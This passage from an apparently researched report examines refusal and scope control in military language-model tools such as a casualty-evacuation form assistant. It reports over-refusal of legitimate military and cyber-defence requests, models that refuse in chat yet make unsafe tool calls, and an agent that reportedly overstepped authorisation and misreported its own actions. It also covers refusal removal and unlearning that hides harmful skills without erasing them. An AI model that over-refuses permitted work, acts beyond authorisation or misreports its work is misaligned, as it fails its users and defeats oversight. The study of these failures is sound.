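| Medical tuning and DPO on harmful requests | 50.1% | 2.0–2.3% | 2.5–3.5% |
| Medical tuning and unlearning of listed harms | 47.0% | 0% | 23.3–25.5% |
| Exclusive unlearning | 44.7% | 0% | 0.1–0.2% |
| OLMo 2 7B, original | 50.6% | 0–0.9% | 26.6–29.2% |
| Medical tuning only | 48.0% | 6.0–13.4% | 45.6–45.9% |
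| Medical tuning and DPO on harmful requests | 48.8% | 0–1.0% | 25.8–28.6% |
| Medical tuning and unlearning of listed harms | 46.3% | 0% | 41.9–42.1% |
| Exclusive unlearning | 47.5% | 0% | 0.2–0.3% |

Medical tuning alone made both models answer more harmful requests, much as booking-support tuning did in Choudhari and Singh's study. Exclusive unlearning nearly eliminated these answers and barely lowered the medical scores. GPT-5 also rated the models' written answers to medical instructions and patients' questions on five-point scales, and the average ratings after exclusive unlearning were within 0.06 points of those after ordinary medical tuning. In the mathematics runs, harmful answers again fell to nearly zero in all four models. Maths scores stayed above the original models' and were roughly level with those after ordinary maths tuning.

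These figures count harmful answers, and a scope covers much more than harm. Tests of unrelated skills come nearer to the question. Here are the same two models after the medical runs:

| Test | Score from guessing | Llama 3.2 3B, before and after | OLMo 2 7B, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| School maths, written answer | about 0% | 18.5% → 0% | 71.3% → 0.4% |
| Easy science questions | 25% | 70.5% → 57.4% | 76.3% → 47.9% |
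| Everyday physical reasoning | 50% | 75.8% → 60.7% | 77.3% → 64.2% |
| General knowledge exam | 25% | 39.3% → 29.8% | 44.2% → 23.1% |

Maths performance collapsed, but some other skills survived. The difference may come partly from the format, since ranking four listed answers takes far less skill than writing one. Sasaki and colleagues explain it differently, noting that the unrelated requests their models still treated as familiar were often close to medicine, such as instructions about health or questions about biology. An evacuation model trained this way would probably lose the ability to write poems but retain much of its information about ketamine.

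After further tuning on just 400 general instruction examples, a model that had undergone unlearning answered about 40% of harmful requests. Sasaki and colleagues conclude that the training suppresses harmful skills without fully erasing them, and they recommend the method only where nobody will tune the model again. An army that updates its tool for each new mission would not meet that condition, so it would have to repeat the unlearning and the tests after every update.

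### What the task itself needs

Suppose a medic says, "Two down, no, three, one's walking, we've got smoke out, watch the tree line." To fill in the form, the model has to replace two with three, work out that two patients are probably on litters, and treat the tree line as a possible enemy position. This takes ordinary English, a little arithmetic, and some understanding of where enemies hide. A model that had lost general language couldn't do it. Sasaki and colleagues trained networks from random weights only on data from the chosen field, and those networks never learned to write properly and scored nearly zero.

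The tool needs to recognise ketamine as a drug, but it doesn't need to know the maximum dose or anything about chess openings. Skills far from the task may therefore be removable without much harm to the task. Skills close to it are harder to remove safely, because a question about which position to strike uses much of the same language as line 6.

The army could instead use software that rejects any output except a valid form or the fixed refusal. This suits the tool because, although it has to process free-form speech, most of what it writes is codes, numbers and call signs. The check prevents the system from outputting a poem, even though the model can still write one. It works less well if the tool also has to ask the medic questions in plain English.

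### Forms a leak takes

A narrowed model sometimes refuses a request and then answers it anyway, which can reveal a skill that narrowing only hid. Software that searches for phrases such as "I can't" would score this reply as a correct refusal, so a judge has to read all of it.

Out-of-scope advice can also appear in an in-scope answer. If a casualty report ends with a question about ketamine, the tool might write a correct nine-line request and add a dose in a remark underneath. A tester who checks only the nine lines would count the request as accepted and miss the leak. The model might also add the dose unasked. This isn't strictly a leak, since nobody made an out-of-scope request, but the medic sees the same untested dose. A classifier that screens requests can't catch this case because the request was in scope, so the army would also need to check the output.

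The most serious form is an action. A model that can send messages, look up positions or book aircraft does so through *tool calls*, structured commands that other software carries out. A model may refuse a request in conversation but make the corresponding tool call when it is able to.

### Refusal in text and in tool calls

In *Behavior Beyond Text*, Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens. They wrote 2,304 prompts about finance, healthcare, education and law, half harmful and half benign. The prompts came in matched sets of three: a plain chat request, a version with tools available, and a version with tools and added pressure. The tools included ones for placing trades, retrieving patient records and changing grades. Twenty fixed rules, written as ordinary code, marked a tool call as unsafe if, for example, it asked for protected data or left out a required approval.

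Their main measure counts only requests that the model refused in chat:

$$\text{divergence}=\frac{\text{requests refused in chat that led to an unsafe tool call}}{\text{requests refused in chat}}$$

Each model received 384 harmful sets. The table shows the results for tools without added pressure, first averaged over three kinds of system prompt and then separately for two of them.

| Model | Refused in chat | Divergence, all prompts | Neutral prompt | Prompt with safety reminders |
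|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | 75.3% | 51.9% | 63% | 39% |
| Mistral 7B | 43.5% | 28.7% | 25% | 23% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 76.0% | 22.9% | 37% | 11% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 63.3% | 13.2% | 25% | 3% |
| Command R 7B | 66.7% | 9.8% | 8% | 4% |

Qwen refused about 289 of the requests in chat but made unsafe tool calls for about 150 of them. Llama refused almost exactly as often in chat but made unsafe calls for less than half as many of the requests it had refused, so a model's refusal rate in text is a poor guide to what it will do with tools. Command R's low figure is less reassuring because the model called a tool for only 11% of harmful requests, and every one of those calls was unsafe.

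The researchers also looked for a cause inside the models. When tools were available, activations in four of the five models pointed less strongly in the direction associated with refusing. Restoring this refusal signal to its chat level stopped 13% to 34% of unsafe calls in four models and 90% in Gemma, mostly because the model then made no call. When a model still made a call, it was usually unsafe. The signal therefore seems to affect whether a model makes a call more than which call it makes.

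One reason for caution is that the prompts with tools also named the tools explicitly, so the wording changed along with access to tools, and Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the two. Llama's rate of unsafe calls is 29% in the main comparison but 61% before any intervention in the experiment that restored the signal, so its figures deserve less weight. All the requests that should have been refused were also harmful. A model might do worse at declining harmless out-of-scope requests, such as booking a supply flight, if it has no safety training against them.

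The fixed rules may be as useful to the army as the results, because code that can mark a tool call as unsafe in a test can also block it in use. The rules flagged only 1.4% to 3.4% of benign runs, but the army would have to write its own rules and check them against real traffic.

### Acting within what someone has authorised

An agent can also fail in the other direction, by refusing work it is allowed to do. *AgentBoundary* (Yang, Mi and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 systems for both failures, using 4,000 tasks in groups of four. The tasks in each group share the same tools and workflow. One looks risky but is authorised, one looks routine but leads to a forbidden action, one is plainly benign and one is plainly harmful. The table shows eight of the systems.

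| System | Risky-looking, authorised tasks completed | Routine-looking, unauthorised tasks handled safely |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 40.4% | 99.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 28.7% | 99.5% |
| Kimi K3 | 58.7% | 99.5% |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 37.1% | 97.4% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 55.9% | 83.6% |
| SmolLM3 3B | 4.6% | 78.7% |
| Granite 3.3 8B | 53.8% | 71.6% |
| Qwen3.8 27B, "uncensored" version | 90.2% | 66.4% |

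The two Qwen rows suggest that a model can fail tasks it has the skill to do. The ordinary version completed 37% of the authorised tasks and the uncensored one 90%, so the ordinary version probably had the skill for most of the tasks it failed. SmolLM3 more likely lacked the skill, since it handled only 2.6% of all the tasks properly. Its 79% score on unauthorised tasks may come more from weakness than from restraint, as with the weakest models in ScopeBench.

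The researchers also trained a separate model to correct an agent's reasoning just before each action. Across ten systems, this model raised completion of the authorised tasks by an average of 18.2 percentage points and safe handling of the unauthorised ones by 5.4. For GPT-5.5, completion rose to 57.8% and safety on the unauthorised tasks stayed at 99.5%, but safety across all four versions fell by 3.9 points.

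These percentages depend on automatic judges. People and the judges agreed to within one point on 91% of helpfulness scores, but the scale runs only from 0 to 3 and the pass mark is 2, so a fail (1) and a pass (2) can count as agreement. AgentBoundary also has no chat-only version of each task, so it can't confirm the gap that Gupta and colleagues found. It does show that current agents are strongly influenced by how risky a task looks, even though they should be judging whether someone has authorised it.

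Developers of the strongest models have the same difficulty. In September 2026 OpenAI shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation" (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, citing the Wall Street Journal). It sometimes continued a task without asking permission and didn't always report accurately what it had done. According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, it also turned to outside tools when that could be unsafe. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* adds that the model had become less likely to give up on hard tasks, and that OpenAI had to weigh this persistence against unauthorised behaviour.

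None of these accounts includes a rate, so they can't show how large the problem was. But persistence could plausibly make more capable agents worse at staying within scope. An evacuation agent that is good at working around obstacles might respond to a jammed radio by trying a channel it isn't cleared to use.

### Should armies keep commercial models out?

If tuning leaves general skills in place, one answer is not to start from a commercial general model. Khlaaf, Myers West and Whittaker (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, make the best-known case for something like this. They call such systems *foundation models*, meaning general-purpose models on which others build, and they are mainly concerned with intelligence, surveillance and targeting. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

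1. Commercial models learn from huge amounts of web text, including personal information, and no method reliably stops that information from contributing to surveillance or targeting.
2. Adversaries can plant harmful material in web data, or work through the many people who label data and rate replies. The resulting faults may stay hidden until something triggers them.
3. Attackers can get round safeguards that a military adds later by fine-tuning.
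4. Military systems normally require traceability, a record of everything that went into them, and commercial models can't supply one.
5. So it may be necessary to insulate military systems, and personal data, from commercial models.

The evidence on hidden skills partly supports the third step. Refusals added by tuning leave much of the original model in place, but an army can't infer from this how often a safeguard will fail in use. The fourth step matters even for a modest tool. If a planted fault changed one digit of a grid reference, the form would still look valid, and no test of scope would find the error.

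One objection to building a separate model is that it might be worse at the job and much more expensive. Michaud and colleagues weren't answering Khlaaf and colleagues, but they observe that the most competent systems in any field today are general ones. They also found that cutting down an existing model took far less data than training a Python model of the same size and quality from scratch. An army that trained its own model from scratch would need a vast amount of ordinary text to teach it English, since casualty reports alone wouldn't be enough. Much of that text would probably come from the web, so the army would again face the problem of tracing it.

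A military-only model trained on that much text would also be a general model. It could write poems and suggest doses, so the army would still have to teach it to decline such requests. Insulation mainly addresses where a model came from and who may have tampered with it, and an army could achieve full insulation without narrowing the model. Khlaaf and colleagues concede that military-only models would remain inaccurate and that outsiders could still extract data by observing the models' outputs.

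The right balance between traceability and capability probably depends on the use. For targeting, the case for paying for a traceable model is strong even if it is somewhat less capable, because a hidden fault could kill many people and an adversary has strong reason to plant one. For evacuation forms, a tuned commercial model seems a reasonable choice for now, with strict limits on its output and a medic who reads the grid reference back before sending. Khlaaf and colleagues recommend that policymakers assess whether military-only models are feasible and more accurate. The evacuation tool would be a cheap place to start, since a small model trained on traceable text is more likely to handle a nine-line form than intelligence analysis.

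## When refusing is the mistake, and what the operator gets instead

An army that tunes a commercial model gets the developer's refusals along with the model's skills. Some of those refusals will block requests the army wants answered, and a medic whose request is refused still has to treat the casualty. Some of the evidence on unwanted refusals comes from military settings, but the experiments on how people decide after a model declines were all done in civilian ones.

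### Refusals that come with the model

EdgeRunner AI sells language models to armed forces. In *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models* (2026), its researchers FitzGerald, Bates and colleagues tested how often 31 public models and three of the company's own refuse military questions. US Army veterans, including one with 20 years in special forces, wrote 221 questions without AI help, choosing ones that soldiers commonly ask and that a model might classify as unsafe. The researchers also used language models to write two larger sets, one with 1,047 questions on 62 subjects, from medical support to drone swarms.

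Software searched each reply for phrases that often signal a refusal, such as "I can't". If it found one, a judge model classified the reply as a safety or policy refusal, a dodge, or a statement that the model lacked the information. Replies without such a phrase counted as answers, and the benchmark did not check whether they were right. The table shows nine of the models and leaves out some replies, mostly dodges or blanks.

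| Model | Veterans' questions: answered | Refused | Synthetic questions: answered | Refused | Lacked information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EdgeRunner 20B | 3.0% | 96.7% | 4.3% | 95.3% | 0.1% |
| gpt-oss-20b (its base model) | 3.0% | 97.0% | 4.3% | 95.3% | 0.3% |
| EdgeRunner Medium | 63.7% | 33.8% | 67.5% | 28.7% | 2.2% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 66.7% | 25.8% | 67.1% | 24.1% | 1.6% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 54.3% | 42.7% | 33.9% | 42.8% | 12.1% |
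| Claude 4.5 Opus | 39.2% | 45.1% | 6.4% | 76.8% | 4.4% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 38.3% | 58.4% | 58.4% | 36.9% | 1.1% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning | 16.6% | 83.3% | 11.4% | 75.2% | 12.4% |
| GPT-5.2 | 4.2% | 95.2% | 2.1% | 89.7% | 1.1% |

Tuning on 1.6 million military records made EdgeRunner 20B about as good as GPT-5 on most of the company's military tests but hardly changed how often the model refused. The gap between 96.7% and 97.0% is less than one question in 221.

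In their 2025 paper on the model, FitzGerald and colleagues report that language models wrote the training questions and answers from military documents, and that very small training steps worked best. This training apparently had little effect on how the model responded to questions that the base model's safety training had taught it to refuse.

Tuning doesn't always preserve refusals. Choudhari and Singh's tuning on booking-support messages removed most refusals of harmful requests. The size of the training steps may explain some of the difference, but the models and the requests differed too. So a deployer can't assume tuning will remove the refusals it dislikes or keep the ones it wants. EdgeRunner Medium refused far less than EdgeRunner 20B, but the researchers didn't test Medium's base model, Mistral Small 3.2, so the tuning may not have caused the difference.

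An inherited refusal can look like a scope refusal, as with the strike question, but it can also block requests that are in scope. An evacuation tool built on gpt-oss-20b might refuse a casualty report because it mentions nerve gas, even though line 9 of the form exists to record it. Testers therefore need casualty reports with alarming content as well as harmless out-of-scope requests.

These rates overstate how often the models would refuse ordinary military requests, because the veterans picked questions that were likely to trigger refusals. The company also has a commercial interest in its conclusion that armed forces need models built without the usual safety training. It keeps the veterans' questions private, though US military members and civil servants can ask to audit them.

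FitzGerald and colleagues also modified EdgeRunner 20B to remove most of its refusals, after which it answered 69.5% of the veterans' questions and scored about 2% lower on other military tasks. They didn't test whether this would also weaken scope refusals that an army had trained into the model. It might, if both kinds of refusal rely on the same internal signal. In AgentBoundary, the "uncensored" version of Qwen3.8 27B was much less safe on unauthorised tasks than the ordinary one. But those tasks tested authorisation, not scope, and an army could train scope refusals after removing the other refusals instead of before.

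### Answers to questions that have none

Many of the 1,047 synthetic questions have no answer. One, about the weaknesses of "the carrier's" electronic warfare equipment, doesn't name the carrier, and others use invented terms. The right reply is that the question lacks something needed to answer it, but no model replied that way to more than 12.4% of the questions. The modified EdgeRunner 20B never did and answered 76.0% of them.

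This looks like improvising on a large scale, but how large depends on a number that FitzGerald and colleagues don't report. Let $u$ be the share of questions that are unanswerable and $a$ the share that a model answers. The share of all questions that are unanswerable but got an answer anyway is at least

$$u+a-1$$

If half the questions were unanswerable, the modified model must have improvised answers to at least 26% of the set, because it left only 24% unanswered. If only a fifth were unanswerable, the minimum is zero, because all of them could in principle be among that 24%. But the model would have had to leave almost exactly the right questions unanswered, which is unlikely because it never reported lacking information.

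The counting method adds to the doubt. The software would count "Which carrier do you mean?" and "I don't have that information" as answers, because neither contains a phrase on the researchers' list. Longer replies would often reach the judge anyway, since the list includes common words such as "safe" and "content". For models that refused nearly everything, such as GPT-5.2, the figures don't show how they would have handled an unanswerable question if they hadn't refused it.

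The refusal rates on this set also need careful interpretation. FitzGerald and colleagues describe its questions as legitimate, but they instructed the model that wrote them to produce requests an assistant "should *refuse* to answer". They also asked it to use generic placeholders instead of sensitive details, which probably explains why so many of the questions can't be answered. So some of the refusals may have been reasonable.

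A report that gives the pickup site as "Falcon" poses the same problem for the evacuation tool as the unnamed carrier. A tool that no longer refuses, and was never trained to ask for clarification, may fill in line 1 with a plausible but invented grid reference. An army that tries to reduce refusals should therefore also measure invented details.

### Refusing people who are allowed to ask

Civilian cyber defenders have a similar problem because they use the same vocabulary as attackers. In the US National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, student teams protect live systems from professional attackers. Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026), in *Defensive Refusal Bias*, analysed 2,390 requests from the competition. All were legitimate, but three models from 2024 (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama-3.3 70B) refused 12.2% of them overall.

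The models refused 30.5% of requests that contained words such as "exploit" or "payload" and 11.2% of the rest. The words may not explain the whole gap, because the two groups contain different requests about different jobs, although the paper calls them equivalent in meaning. The models refused 34.3% of requests about analysing malware and none about reading logs. The words alone predicted refusals barely better than chance, while a numerical representation of the full request predicted them well. The models seem to have refused requests that, as a whole, resembled harmful ones. A scope classifier may make a similar mistake by stopping a casualty report that resembles a targeting question.

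The models refused more often when told that a request was authorised. They refused 21.8% of requests that included such a claim, for instance that the user was on the defending team. When the researchers removed the claims from the same requests, refusals fell to 13.7%. This is stronger evidence than the keyword comparison because the tasks stayed the same. The highest refusal rate in the study, 50%, was for requests with both a keyword and a claim of authorisation, but the published percentages imply that there were only about ten such requests.

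Campbell (2026), in *AI Safety as Denial-of-Service for Defenders*, suggests that authorisation should come from the system instead of from text in a prompt. That seems right for the army as well. Attackers can type "I'm authorised" as easily as medics can, so there is some reason to distrust the phrase, whereas software can check a login. Campbell also reports that models were somewhat more likely to help when a user described damage already happening. This is mildly encouraging for a tool whose users report injuries, though the effect disappeared when the request contained attack vocabulary.

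A military test with few refusals shows how much these rates depend on the questions. *ARMOR 2025* (Johns, Jin and colleagues, 2026) gave 21 models 519 multiple-choice questions on the law of war, rules of engagement and military ethics. One question is about what limits an attack that would probably kill 15 civilians. The models got 81% to 95% of the questions right, and none refused more than 1.7%. GPT-5 Mini refused none of them, though it refused 94.7% of the veterans' questions in EdgeRunner's test.

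Johns and colleagues checked their questions by hand to keep out violence, so that particular words would not set off safety filters, while the veterans looked for questions that would trigger refusals. Asking a model to choose A, B or C is also a milder request than asking it for a plan. Neither rate applies to military requests in general, and an army would need to measure the rate on its own casualty reports.

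Johns and colleagues argue that even rare refusals matter because they cluster in serious situations, such as when troops may open fire. That is plausible, but their table lists only 33 refusals across all the models, too few to establish a pattern. The table also lists only seven refusals for DeepSeek R1, although they describe it in the text as refusing in nine categories. Still, they sensibly recommend that models distinguish lawful requests from prohibited ones, with a separate checker that passes doubtful cases to a person.

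### Who should draw the limits?

If a developer's safety training stops soldiers from doing lawful work, an armed force may ask for a model without that training. In September 2026, The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* described a contract document, released after a lawsuit, that makes such a request. The document defines "OpenAI Mission Models" as models for national security uses that "have minimal refusal rates".

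The document is good evidence that the Pentagon wanted such models, but whether OpenAI ever agreed to provide them is disputed. A separate document, which both sides signed on 6 February, indicates that OpenAI accepted the version of the contract containing the clause. A government lawyer confirmed that the released text was the signed version, withdrew that confirmation hours later, and eventually said the text was not the final version. OpenAI says that it rejected the wording in a draft and that the Pentagon removed it. The Pentagon says the phrase appears in no active contract with the company. A later version, signed on 27 February, has the same heading about Mission Models, but the government blacked out the text beneath it. The Intercept is suing OpenAI over copyright.

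The people involved disagree about who should decide what a military model refuses:

- **The armed force.** FitzGerald and colleagues argue that a model must not refuse a soldier's legitimate question. They would remove only the safety behaviours that get in the way of a mission and keep the others.
- **The developer.** Anthropic wanted its contract to prohibit use in autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, and says its deal for classified networks collapsed when the Pentagon refused. The Trump administration then labelled the company a supply-chain risk, a designation that a federal judge overturned in August.
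- **The state, without handing the job to companies.** Heidy Khlaaf, whose case against commercial models in military systems came up earlier, thinks "minimal refusal" probably means little or no safeguards. She also objects to private companies deciding matters of war that are a state's obligation.

OpenAI says its own agreement contains red lines on autonomous killing and spying on Americans. The Intercept reads the wording as ultimately permitting any use the government considers legal.

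The best argument for the armed force is that it answers for the outcome and knows what its soldiers need. A developer can't foresee that a medic will have to write about nerve gas. The best argument for the developer is that an armed force is a poor judge of its own restraint, and that a company is entitled to refuse to help with things it thinks are wrong. But training a model to refuse is a crude way to enforce either side's limits. A contract can forbid two or three specific uses, while a model that refuses 97% of difficult military questions also blocks much that neither side meant to forbid. However, a developer can't see what happens on a classified network, so a limit that exists only in the contract depends on the customer's honesty.

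Little of this dispute applies to the evacuation tool, whose scope is far narrower than anything either side wants to forbid. Its commander decides what the tool is for, and that decision is separate from whether a request is harmful. "Minimal refusal rates" would still be a bad specification, because a system that answers everything would meet it. A better contract would set a maximum rate of false refusals on the army's own casualty reports and a minimum refusal rate on its list of out-of-scope requests.

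### How people decide after a model defers

Designers of selective systems often assume that once a model steps aside, people decide as well as they would have without it. Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021), in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, tested this with 198 people who looked for animals in photographs from automatic cameras. Each person judged 80 difficult images that a model had deferred on. The messages told them that the model had deferred, what it had guessed, both or neither. The model's guesses were right half the time. The researchers published two of these four accuracies, and their averages imply the other two:

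| | Guess hidden | Guess shown |
|---|---|---|
| Not told that the model deferred | 58.4% | about 56.5% |
| Told that the model deferred | 61.9% | about 59% |

People did best when they knew the model had deferred but didn't see its guess. Bondi and colleagues think the deferral message made people concentrate harder, though they didn't measure how long anyone took. Seeing only the model's guess raised accuracy by 5.1 points when the guess was right and lowered it by 8.7 when it was wrong. These effects are small, and the researchers doubt they would hold for other tasks or for experts.

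They didn't hold in the study closest to the medic's situation. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) asked 259 hospital clinicians to treat patients described in written cases, all of whom were struggling to breathe. Each patient could have pneumonia, heart failure, chronic lung disease, any combination of the three, or none. An AI model scored each condition separately. For half of the clinicians, it withheld the wrong scores and a few right ones, and showed a message that it deferred to them.

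On the conditions the model got wrong, clinicians without AI chose the right treatment 62% of the time. When they saw the wrong scores, the rate fell to 50%. Withholding the scores recovered only part of the loss and changed the kind of mistake they made. Clinicians who saw the message failed to give needed treatment significantly more often than they had without AI, especially if they had never used AI at work.

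They had all confirmed beforehand that a deferral did not indicate whether the patient had the condition. Perhaps some still took the missing score to mean there was nothing to find. The cases without AI always came first, so tiredness may also have contributed. The researchers used the correct diagnoses to build the system, and a real one would be less accurate in choosing which scores to withhold.

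The mix of deferred cases can also affect the people who receive them. Systems that defer when unsure tend to defer rare cases more often. In *Too Much of the Same*, Pesenti, Teso and colleagues (2026) found that three methods set to defer about 10% of cases in one set of chest X-rays deferred 38% to 48% of those with a collapsed lung. They then asked 226 people to sort 150 deferred images of galaxies into two types. People who saw mostly one type made more mistakes on that type than people who saw a balanced mix, probably because they expected both types to be common and began to doubt correct answers when the same one kept coming up.

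A model that defers to a person may help more if it also offers guidance. In a pilot study, *Trustworthy and Practical AI for Healthcare* (2024) had a language model hand uncertain cases to people with guidance attached. Every participant was more accurate with the guidance than without it, and it helped even when the model was wrong. This seems to conflict with Bondi and colleagues' finding that showing people the model's guess did harm. The difference may be that guidance gives people something to check and a bare guess doesn't, but a pilot study isn't enough to confirm this.

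All of these people were making decisions that the model had also tried to make. When a tool declines a medic's dose question, it hasn't tried to answer it. It also matters who decides afterwards. *Should I stay or should I show?* (2026) separates systems that assign the decision to a person or a model from those where the person always decides and the system only chooses whether to show its advice. Declining a dose question withholds advice and leaves the medic to decide, while connecting the medic to a doctor moves the decision to someone better placed to make it.

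### What the medic should see

A bare "I can't help with that" leaves the medic guessing whether to reword the request, call someone or give up. Suppose the tool has wrongly refused a casualty report. In the cyber study, removing claims of authority from a group of requests eliminated about 37% of the refusals. If each rewording of the report works that often and takes 15 seconds, the medic needs $1/0.37$, or about 2.7, attempts on average, which take about 40 seconds. About one medic in six ($0.63^4\approx 0.16$) would still have no form after four attempts, which take a minute. The real odds are probably worse, because a report that has failed twice is likely to fail again for the same reason.

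The tool should therefore offer another route after the first refusal. Under fire nobody will read a paragraph, so the message has to be short, and its most important words are whether a request has gone out. A medic who wrongly believes that an aircraft is coming is worse off than one with no tool. These messages are suggestions that nobody has tested:

| Situation | What the tool shows |
|---|---|
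| The tool wrongly stops a casualty report | "NOT SENT. Fill in by hand or read over radio," above a blank form |
| The report gives the site as "Falcon" | "NOT SENT. Need grid for Falcon." |
| The tool can't work out line 9 | "NOT SENT. Line 9: any chemical hazard?" |
| The medic asks for a ketamine dose | "No dose advice here. This doesn't mean don't treat. Doctor: channel 3." |
| The medic asks which position to strike | "Not handled here. Fires desk: channel 5." |

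The line 9 message is based on the clinicians' mistakes. A form with eight lines filled in and one left empty resembles their screen, where some scores appeared and others didn't, and a hurried reader may take an empty hazard line to mean no hazard. The software should not send the form until someone fills in the line, and it should prompt the medic for the missing fact without suggesting a value, since a wrong suggestion can mislead more than a right one helps.

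The dose message includes a statement that the refusal isn't advice against the drug, which is meant to prevent undertreatment. This may not be enough, because the clinicians had confirmed a similar statement and still undertreated. Reaching a doctor is the better remedy. The message should name a role that is always staffed, because a particular doctor may be asleep or dead. If the link is down, the tool can show the first-aid card that army doctors approved in advance.

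The army also has to decide where refused requests go. In the earlier example of 1,000 requests, the classifier stopped 48, of which 29 were genuine casualty reports. If all 48 went to the doctor, most would belong with the evacuation desk. If they all went to an officer who expected mostly stray questions, that officer might start to doubt genuine reports because so many arrived, as the people sorting galaxies seem to have done. Sending reports and questions to different desks, and telling each desk what mix to expect, should reduce both problems.

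Another system, such as a tool that looks up doses, could take some of the questions. It should receive the casualty report along with the question so that the medic doesn't have to repeat the patient's weight and injuries. The tool would need its own written scope and tests, because otherwise it too could answer questions it shouldn't.

A handover between machines needs even more care, because software may not detect a refusal. Campbell and colleagues warn that an automated defender could be refused, fail silently and report its task as complete. If a larger system calls the evacuation tool, the tool should return a fixed error code that stops the larger system from marking the request as sent, and an alarm should alert a person.

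Better handovers also mean the tool should decline more often. Chow's rule sets a higher confidence threshold for answering when abstaining does less harm, and a medic who can reach a doctor in ten seconds loses little from a refusal. Refusals do more harm when the radio fails, so the army should test its refusal messages with the link working and with it cut. It should measure how long medics take to send an evacuation request or get an answer from someone qualified, and count how many give up.
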